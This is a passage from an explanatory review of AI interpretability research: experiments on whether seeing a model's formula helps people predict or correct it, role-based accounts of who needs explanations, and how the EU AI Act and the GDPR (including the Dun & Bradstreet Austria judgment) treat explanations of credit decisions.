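The argument doesn't apply to an explanation that brings in outside evidence, such as a quotation from a trusted source. Where it does apply, the missing knowledge can be of two types, which *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes as intuition about relevance and intuition about mechanism. Most people know that bathrooms are relevant to a flat's price. To object to the apartment formula, they also need some idea of how bathrooms affect the price, in particular that a third adds little to a one-bedroom flat.

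Detecting errors depends on predicting outputs only when the errors haven't happened yet. To foresee a failure on an input that nobody has tried, a person needs to know *f*(*x*) and predict *g*(*x*). If the output is already on the screen, they still need to know *f*(*x*) to recognise that it is wrong, but they don't have to predict *g*(*x*).

None of this settles what usually happens. A short person can be heavy, but taller people still tend to weigh more.

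### Four experiments with one price formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested several abilities together in their apartment experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

The main design had four groups. Participants saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and saw either its coefficients (the number by which it multiplies each input) or only the price it produced. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. The researchers chose the coefficients and flats so that all four groups saw the same model price for each flat, rounded to the nearest $100,000, except for a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, which the two models priced differently. For the other flats, any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

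In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats, learning the true sale price of each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new flat they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Besides the simulation error, which is the distance between the guess and the model's price, the researchers used two measures of how far people accepted the model's price:

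- *Deviation* is |*m* − *u*ₐ|, where *m* is the model's price and *u*ₐ is the participant's own estimate after seeing it.
- *Weight of advice* is |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|, where *u*₁ is the participant's estimate before seeing the model's price and *u*₂ is the estimate afterwards.

The researchers added weight of advice in the third experiment because deviation can't distinguish a person who was persuaded from one who already agreed. Suppose the model prices a flat at $800,000. One participant changes her estimate from $600,000 to $700,000, while another says $700,000 from the start and doesn't change it. Both have a deviation of $100,000, but the first participant's weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway towards the model's price, and the second's is 0 because he didn't move.

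The large mistake was the invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which both models greatly overpriced. The table summarises the results.

| Experiment | Participants | Predicting the model's price | Accepting it on ordinary flats | Correcting the overpriced flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two inputs and visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
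| 2: prices divided by ten | 750 | Best with two inputs and visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 3: own estimate first | 1,000 | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4: warning for half the participants | 800 | Not measured | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, but no significant difference with a warning |

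For ordinary flats, the comparison is between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model, the pair the researchers had expected to differ most. They chose the size of the first experiment to give an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. On these flats, people would have done better on average by adopting the model's price than by adjusting it.

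Seeing the model's coefficients helped people predict its output only when there were few of them. In both of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worse than every other group, including those shown no coefficients, at predicting the model's output and at estimating the sale price. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The results were even worse for unusual flats. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its absurd price for the three-bathroom flat. For the real two-bathroom flat, they did not differ significantly from other participants in how far they deviated from the model's price, but their estimates were further from the true sale price. People who had no model made more accurate estimates than every group that had one.

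### Why seeing the formula made people worse at correcting it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which people busy with coefficients fail to notice that a flat has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's price while they gave their own estimate. Those who predicted the model well were therefore looking at a very high price. Those who couldn't see the coefficients often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low and had a more sensible number to start from. If this is right, predicting the model accurately contributed to participants' failure to correct its errors.

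In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of all twelve flats before they saw the model, and they were shown their own estimate again when they gave their final answer. Visible coefficients no longer significantly affected how well they corrected the mistake, which fits both explanations.

In a pilot for that experiment, people estimated a flat's price, then saw the model and its price for that flat, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next. Oddly, those with the visible two-input formula gave first estimates that were closer to the model's price, which they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the $350,000 per bathroom from earlier flats and were using it to value new ones. This helps on ordinary flats, where the formula is fairly accurate. On an unusual flat, however, a person who has adopted the model's rule no longer has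 the independent opinion they would need to notice that it is wrong.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing stage, so participants had no guess to anchor on. It used two invented flats, the original and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. Half the participants saw a red message telling them to take the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole cause. With the message, everyone did better and seeing the coefficients was no longer a disadvantage.

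This is good evidence for overload, with two reservations. The warning reduced the difference to almost nothing for the original flat, but for the stranger one a difference in the same direction remained, though it was not statistically significant. The warning also told people where to look, so the result shows that people with the formula in front of them can correct an error once someone points to the cause, which is easier than finding the cause themselves.

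### What the apartment experiments did not measure

When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write of people "following" the model's predictions, they mean accepting the predicted price or moving towards it, not following the model's decision process. Their experiments measured only prediction, reliance and correction. They did not ask participants which term had made a flat expensive, though the visible coefficients gave participants the means to answer, and the low simulation errors for the two-input formula suggest that many could have done so.

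The results also compare only groups. The group that saw the two-input formula was better at predicting and worse at correcting, but the best predictors within that group were not necessarily the worst correctors. The anchoring explanation implies some link of this kind within the group, but other explanations do not.

The participants were lay people, and they used one linear model for one task. The researchers add that people may have distrusted the two-input model because they could see six facts that it didn't use, or the eight-input model because the total number of rooms had a negative weight. The result might be different with estate agents as participants, or with a decision tree in place of a formula.

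The paper also contains a counterexample. The researchers designed the three-bathroom flat by reading the formula, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. So the coefficients that distracted people pricing flats helped people who were looking for faults, had time to think, and understood both linear models and housing.

### Three levels of evaluation

The cheapest way to test interpretability is often to test something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to how far they are from real use:

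- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. For the pneumonia model, doctors would decide which patients to admit.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task. Lay participants might look at the model's graphs and predict its output for a new patient.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A researcher might count the model's terms and treat fewer terms as more interpretable.

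The most realistic level of evaluation takes up experts' time and may be unethical for an untested method, so Doshi-Velez and Kim don't recommend always using it. They say each level should inform the others. Counting terms, for example, makes most sense once experiments have confirmed that people cope better with fewer terms. A simplified task can stand in for a real one only if success at the first is correlated with success at the second. When the simplified task is prediction and the real one includes catching errors, this substitution depends on the two abilities rising together.

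Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They simulated an AI system that looked at a photograph of a meal and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the meal's nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement either by showing four plates that it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

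In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanations and the true fat content, then predicted what the system would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the system's recommendations and explanations. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the system's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
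| Judged the meal correctly when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted this version more, after the prediction task | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted this version more, after judging meals | 35% | 65% |

The prediction task did not indicate that people would catch more errors when shown similar plates. Asking people which version they trusted would have been even more misleading, because those who judged the meals themselves mostly trusted the version with which they made more mistakes.

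Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much attention they demand. People have to read an explanation to predict a system's decision from it, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. However, each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. A difference in what participants knew may also matter as much as attention, because those who predicted were shown the true fat content and never had to use their own knowledge of food.

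### Language models as judges

Some researchers now save further effort by replacing the people with language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-written accounts of a model's outputs are also useful. Their model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the accounts and acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements across five experiments. The accounts did not improve the judges' accuracy in any experiment. When the researchers fed the forecasting model unusual inputs, the accounts appeared to make the judges less likely to flag its predictions as unreliable.

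The experiment labelled "forward simulatability" tested error detection, which shows how loosely the names of these abilities are used. The judge saw the model's forecast, so there was no output left to predict, and had to say whether it was off by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30%, or by more. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 fell in the 5% to 15% band, so a judge who always chose that band would have scored 48%. The judges scored between 36% and 42%, whatever information they received. Since they did worse than a constant answer even with the model's overall accuracy figures, we can learn little from the result about how much an explanation could help a capable reader.

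Language models may also be poor substitutes because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns, a language model asked to predict another model's output can bypass the explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a separate measure of error detection called verifiability, which is whether a justification helps someone judge if a given answer is correct. The paper contrasts this with simulatability, which concerns what the model would do with a changed input.

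### The same explanation, several tasks

The evidence so far that the three abilities don't always rise and fall together comes from comparing prediction with decisions about flats and food. Experiments that vary the explanation in artificial settings give more mixed results.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found abilities that rose and fell together. Participants read sets of rules about what aliens like to eat or which drugs suit them, such as a rule that calm aliens want vegetables when it is sunny. Each person worked out what the rules recommended, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and said whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367 who met their criteria.

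Complicated rules slowed people down, and the same kinds of complexity slowed them most in every task. New defined concepts could add about 20 seconds to an answer and longer rules could add about 10, while repeated terms added a few seconds at most. The changed-fact questions took longest and produced the most mistakes. Differences between the rule sets had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed.

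These results seem to reflect a single underlying ease of use, but only across tasks that require the same skill, reading rules and applying them. The experiments used aliens so that outside knowledge would be useless, and participants checked a recommendation against the rules, not against what was good for the alien. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) calls tasks of this type intrinsic and contrasts them with extrinsic tasks, such as using an explanation together with observations of the world to identify when a system is about to make a mistake. Lage and colleagues therefore give good evidence that performance on intrinsic tasks rises and falls together, but none about whether error detection follows the same pattern.

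Even tasks that need no outside knowledge can call for different explanations. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) also used aliens, and gave each of three groups a different task. One group predicted an output, another predicted how it would change with the input, and the third decided whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait. The third task is a simple test of following the process, because participants must work out which inputs produced the result but don't need to know why the trait is forbidden.

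The explanations listed inputs and how much each one mattered. Some were as faithful as possible to the model's behaviour at one point, others stayed stable from one input to the next, and others mentioned few inputs. Faithful explanations were best for spotting the forbidden trait, since the doctor sometimes used it only slightly and a simplified list would leave it out. Stable explanations were best for changed inputs.

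Faithfulness and stability can conflict. Suppose a model's predicted apartment price generally rises with floor area but dips slightly between 720 and 730 square feet. For a 726-square-foot apartment, a faithful explanation would be that more space lowers the price, which is true of one extra square foot. Someone who used it to predict the price with 200 more square feet would wrongly expect a lower price. A stable explanation would be that more space generally raises the price. This would lead to the right prediction but misdescribe what the model does at 726 square feet.

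The human evidence for this is limited. Nofshin and colleagues had 156 participants who passed their comprehension checks, or about ten for each combination of task and explanation. They had used simulated users to predict 17 differences between explanations, and 7 of these appeared among all participants. The number rose to 13 among the better-performing half of each group, but this left only about five people per group. Dropping the low scorers also narrows the spread of results, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The most secure finding is the advantage of faithful explanations for spotting the forbidden trait, which held among all participants and against every alternative.

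### One hidden property, or several under one name

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that interpretability is a latent property, meaning that nobody can set or measure it directly. Researchers can change factors that influence it, such as the number of inputs, and measure its effects, such as how well people predict the model's outputs or correct its mistakes. Psychologists similarly infer intelligence from many tests, and they have reason to, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

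The apartment experiments count against the simplest version of this view, which is that a model, as presented to a given person, has a single degree of interpretability and that every ability improves as it rises. Showing people a short formula improved their predictions, so it must have raised the model's interpretability if this view is right, but it also made them worse at correcting a large mistake.

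A defender can reply that error detection also depends on attention, which the formula took up. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage vanished when a warning restored attention. But if the simple version were right, people who can see the formula should correct the mistake better than people who can't once attention is no longer the obstacle, and they did only about as well. This objection isn't decisive, because the warning may have made the task so easy that seeing the formula couldn't help.

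A looser version allows each factor to affect each ability differently, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do. This version fits all the results, but only because it would fit any results. If a high score for prediction gives no information about the score for error detection, the hidden property supposedly behind both does not help explain the results.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a way to test this with data. Researchers would build a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and each cell would record how well people did. Standard statistical techniques could then find the smallest number of underlying dimensions needed to account for the results. Suppose method A improves prediction by 5 points and error detection by 10, while method B improves them by 10 and 20. One dimension is enough, because both of B's gains are twice A's. If B instead improved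 prediction by 10 points and lowered error detection by 5, no single score could describe both methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected several dimensions, including how much time people have and how expert they are, and warned that filling in the table would be expensive.

Researchers often make assumptions about whether the three abilities rise and fall together. Virgolin and colleagues pooled answers to two kinds of quiz question, about a formula's value and about its general behaviour, assuming that both measured interpretability equally well. Readers therefore cannot tell from the combined score whether people can also reason about the formulas they can calculate.

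On present evidence, "interpretability" is better understood as several properties that share some causes. One cause is simplicity, since short formulas and rules help people with several tasks. Error detection is the least likely to follow from the other abilities, because it depends on subject knowledge that neither the model nor most explanations contain. Lukassen and colleagues similarly say that usefulness "is not a single construct".

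People can still use "interpretability" for all three abilities if they specify what it includes. Barbiero and colleagues, for example, count a model as interpretable only if it meets four separate conditions, including predictability. Anyone who adopts such a definition has to test each condition, because meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others.

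## Whose ability counts: users, standards and law

The result of any test of whether a model is understood depends on who takes it. Two people looking at the same model may differ in how much mathematics they know, how much they know about its subject, how much of it the owner lets them see, and what they want to do with it. One can therefore understand all she needs to while the other understands almost nothing.

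### One credit model, four people

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 60:

score = 40 + (monthly income in hundreds of euros) + 2 × (years in current job) − 15 × (missed payments in the past two years) − 10 (if the applicant moved house in the past year)

An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has been in her job for three years, has missed one payment and has just moved. She scores 40 + 24 + 6 − 15 − 10 = 45, so the bank refuses her.

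The developer wants to improve the model. Suppose people who move house to start better jobs usually repay their loans. To correct their scores, she has to know that the formula subtracts ten points for a move, whatever the reason, and how training produced that number. She needs to follow the process in detail and predict how scores will change when she edits the formula.

The loan officer has to decide whether to trust a score. Suppose the income field holds the average of the past three months, and a nurse who normally earns €2,400 a month has just come back from unpaid leave. The system records her income as €800, which makes her score 16 points too low. An officer who knows what the field contains can catch this error without seeing the formula.

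The auditor looks for unsound rules that affect many people. The ten-point penalty for moving may fall mostly on young tenants and have little to do with whether they repay. To find out, he needs records of who repaid and either the formula or permission to run many trial applications.

The applicant wants to check that the bank's information about her is right and to know what would have changed the decision, but she doesn't need to predict anyone else's score. She would have scored 60 and got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment. If she hadn't moved, she would have scored 55, and the bank would still have refused her.

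All four could use this formula if the bank showed it to them. If the bank replaced the formula with a large neural network, the applicant could still learn which changes would have got her the loan, because the bank could run altered versions of her application through the network. The officer could still learn what the income field contains. But the developer could no longer see why a recent move lowers the score, or change that effect alone. The applicant would still get most of what she needs, while the developer would get much less, despite knowing far more about the network.

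### Purposes and roles

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that understanding a system has no value in itself and matters only as far as it helps people reach their goals. They sort people into three groups by what they want from the system, and each group needs a different type of understanding:

- *Affectees*, such as the applicant, can change at most the inputs. They need to know how the output would have differed if the inputs had been different.
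- *Users*, such as the loan officer, need to know what the system is for, what its output means, and under which conditions it works well.
- *Engineers*, such as the developer, need to know the internal causes of the output so that they can change them.

The groups depend on goals instead of job titles, so an auditor who wants to know how a model works inside counts as an Engineer even if he has never built one. Zhou and Danks think Engineers can almost never get what they need from deep networks, but Affectees can through test queries. They also point out that only Engineers need the details a company would probably want to keep secret. A bank therefore can't refuse to tell an applicant what would have changed its decision on the grounds that its formula is confidential.

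Their theory treats understanding as whatever helps people reach their goals, so a false statement about a system can make it more intelligible, a consequence they admit is surprising. They mostly have simplifications in mind. These do no harm as long as they are wrong only about cases the person never meets, but people who use a simplified model in place of a black box often can't tell which cases those are. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) makes the need for a true explanation depend on the application. A service robot may give a puzzled user any plausible account that fits its behaviour, but people investigating an accident or checking legal compliance need the true reason for the decision.

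*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability relative to an audience, as the level to which an agent gains, and can use, the information a system provides. It distinguishes six roles: creators, operators, executors, decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. In its loan example, the operators are staff who deal with customers, and the executors are senior employees who decide how the bank will act on a score.

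The data-subjects are people whose records trained the model, such as earlier borrowers, and they want to know what happens to their data. If one of them asks the bank to delete her record, the deletion can immediately change the outputs of a model that compares each new applicant with stored cases, but a neural network's outputs stay the same until someone retrains it. She would not learn this from an explanation of why one applicant was refused.

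Tomsett and colleagues also show that the roles can conflict. An applicant may want to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that she will manipulate it, for instance by giving her parents' address to hide a recent move. An examiner investigating an old refusal needs the system to respond exactly as it did when it made the decision, which could be very expensive if the model updates continuously.

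Tomsett and colleagues derived their roles by discussing scenarios and call the result a first draft. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that frameworks of this kind are too coarse and treat roles as fairly static. Such frameworks tend to assign tools for inspecting individual cases to a model's creators, who know most about machine learning, but an auditor with much less expertise may want the same tools. People in the same role also differ in what they know, as when one refused applicant is an accountant and another has never seen a credit report. Knowing someone's role is a useful start, but a designer still has to find out what that person knows and wants to do.

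### Who used explanations in practice

Early studies of industry suggest that the people who built models benefited most from explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from around thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why a model performed badly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used explanations.

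Machine learning engineers were the most common readers of these explanations, and they used them mainly to check models before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use. The readers were engineers in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None of the explanations went to the person the decision affected. In one example, which concerned access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, engineers received explanations of what would have to change for the output to change, which is the type of information an applicant needs.

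The interviews suggest several reasons. Organisations generally judged explanations against the views of subject experts, and the two often disagreed, partly because the models had picked up accidental patterns in the data. An engineer can use such a disagreement to find a fault, but a company may not want to show it to a customer. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited. Others suggested changes that no real person could make, or risked revealing private data.

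Most of the organisations that had used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where several of the researchers worked, so these organisations may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are evidence about practice at the end of the 2010s, before companies widely used language models, which can write an explanation for any customer in seconds.

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied practitioners and divided the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers of models. They found that interpretability depended on a person's role in the organisation and that people negotiated it with one another at different stages of a project. If so, the outcome is likely to favour people who take part in the negotiation over those who don't, such as refused applicants.

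### Certifying an ability that depends on the reader

If interpretability depends on the reader, it may seem impossible to certify. An inspector can measure a model's accuracy on a fixed set of cases and publish one number, but she can't check whether the bank's letters make sense to every future applicant. A company could also claim that its system is interpretable to some reader who is expert enough, and nobody could prove it wrong.

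A standard for interpretability can account for differences between readers by naming the reader and the task. Safety rules for other products routinely do this. For example, a sign that limits a lift to eight people assumes a typical weight per person, and an inspector can still check the lift against that limit.

For the bank's refusal letters, a standard might specify a test like this:

1. Recruit 100 adults with no financial training.
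2. Give each of them a refused application and the bank's letter about it.
3. Show them four possible changes to the application, only one of which would have led to approval.
4. Pass the letters if at least 80 people choose the right change within five minutes.

Guessing would give about 25 right answers. The inspector gets the correct answers by running the changed applications through the model, so a convincing letter that gives false reasons would probably fail. A letter that only states which change would have worked would pass easily. That would spoil an experiment on how well people understand a model, but it is what the applicant needs here.

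A certificate based on this test would be narrow. It would not cover loan officers, who would need a different test with some corrupted applications mixed in, scored for both missed errors and false alarms. It might also lapse whenever the bank retrained the model. And 20 of the 100 people could fail to understand the letter without affecting the result, so whoever sets the pass mark decides how many applicants the bank may leave confused. Despite these drawbacks, the test would check something that matters, which is whether applicants can use the letters. A single score for the model would take less work but would not measure this.

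A standard can also specify the type of explanation required. Sheh and Monteath suggest classifying explanations in three ways: whether they come from the actual decision process or from an outside observer, whether they cover only how the model used its inputs or also how the model came to be that way, and whether they concern one decision or the model's general behaviour. They warn that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation reflects the actual process. Tests on users therefore need to be paired with a technical check that it does.

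According to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development in December 2025. NIST's framework defines interpretability by what an output means to its user, but the definition includes no threshold that a system must meet.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for the organisation that uses a high-risk system, the people who oversee it and the people it affects. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, included assessing people's creditworthiness when the Act was adopted.

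*Article 13* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. The provider, which develops it, must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups. They must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

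A provider could apparently meet these requirements by explaining to the bank what a score of 45 means and for which applicants it is unreliable, without showing the bank the formula. This is close to what Zhou and Danks say Users need. "Interpret" here means understanding the output, which doesn't necessarily include following how the model produced it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, comes closest to requiring error detection. The provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

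People who are able to detect errors may still miss them. In the trial with a biased diagnostic model, clinicians had medical training and were given explanations, but they still did worse with the model than without it. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In lending, a loan officer might notice a wrong income figure, but mistaken refusals are harder to detect. The bank learns when a borrower defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

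Article 14 requires people to check individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

A separate provision covers refused applicants. According to RGPD's unofficial online copy, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

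Unlike the data protection rules on automated decisions, this wording also covers a decision by a loan officer who relied on the score. But it doesn't mention what would have changed the result. A bank might tell the applicant that its system produced a low score and that the main elements were her payment history and her recent move. She would know that both counted against her, but not that one of them alone was enough for the bank to refuse the loan. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European federation of consumer groups, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

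### Which duties the Omnibus postponed

Companies do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators hurried it through to take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties on human oversight now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The same dates apply to Article 13.

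It is less clear whether Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, applies yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has apparently applied since August. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, in which case nobody could use the right before then.

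### A refused phone contract

Applicants have a stronger right under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

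An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating company, had found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment to her, but the company claimed that this would reveal a trade secret. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the assessment the phone company had acted on.

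An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by that court recommended giving her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

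The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and how, and the company must explain this even if the calculation is complicated. If the result it reported to her differed from the one it sent to the phone company, it must also explain the difference.

The Court held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. People have a right to the explanation so that they can give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and most people couldn't do that with only a complex formula. The Court judges an explanation by what the recipient can do with it. Under the definitions that treat access to the whole computation as an explanation,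 Dun & Bradstreet could have met its duty by printing the formula.

The word "actually" adds a requirement of faithfulness, because a clear letter with invented reasons would not describe the procedure the company applied.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Zhou and Danks assign this type of understanding to Affectees, and a company could provide it even for a neural network. But a true statement of this kind can still leave out something the applicant would want to contest. The bank in the earlier example could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. She would learn how to do better next time, but not that moving house had lowered her score by ten points, which she might consider unfair. The Court requires that people know which data the system used and how it used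 them. This should give her that information, as long as national courts don't accept the "what if" statement instead.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant sees. An official may then see the formula while the applicant gets a short plain-language account, so the official must be able to follow the calculation and check that the account is true.

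The EU has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case they were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force. None of these provisions requires anyone to be able to predict a model's outputs in general.

| Text | Whose understanding it protects | Ability required | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer, such as a bank | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
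| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system, such as loan officers | Detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, such as a refused applicant | Understand the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before December 2027 |
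| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A person subject to a fully automated decision | Understand which of their data the system used and how, well enough to contest the decision | Already in force |
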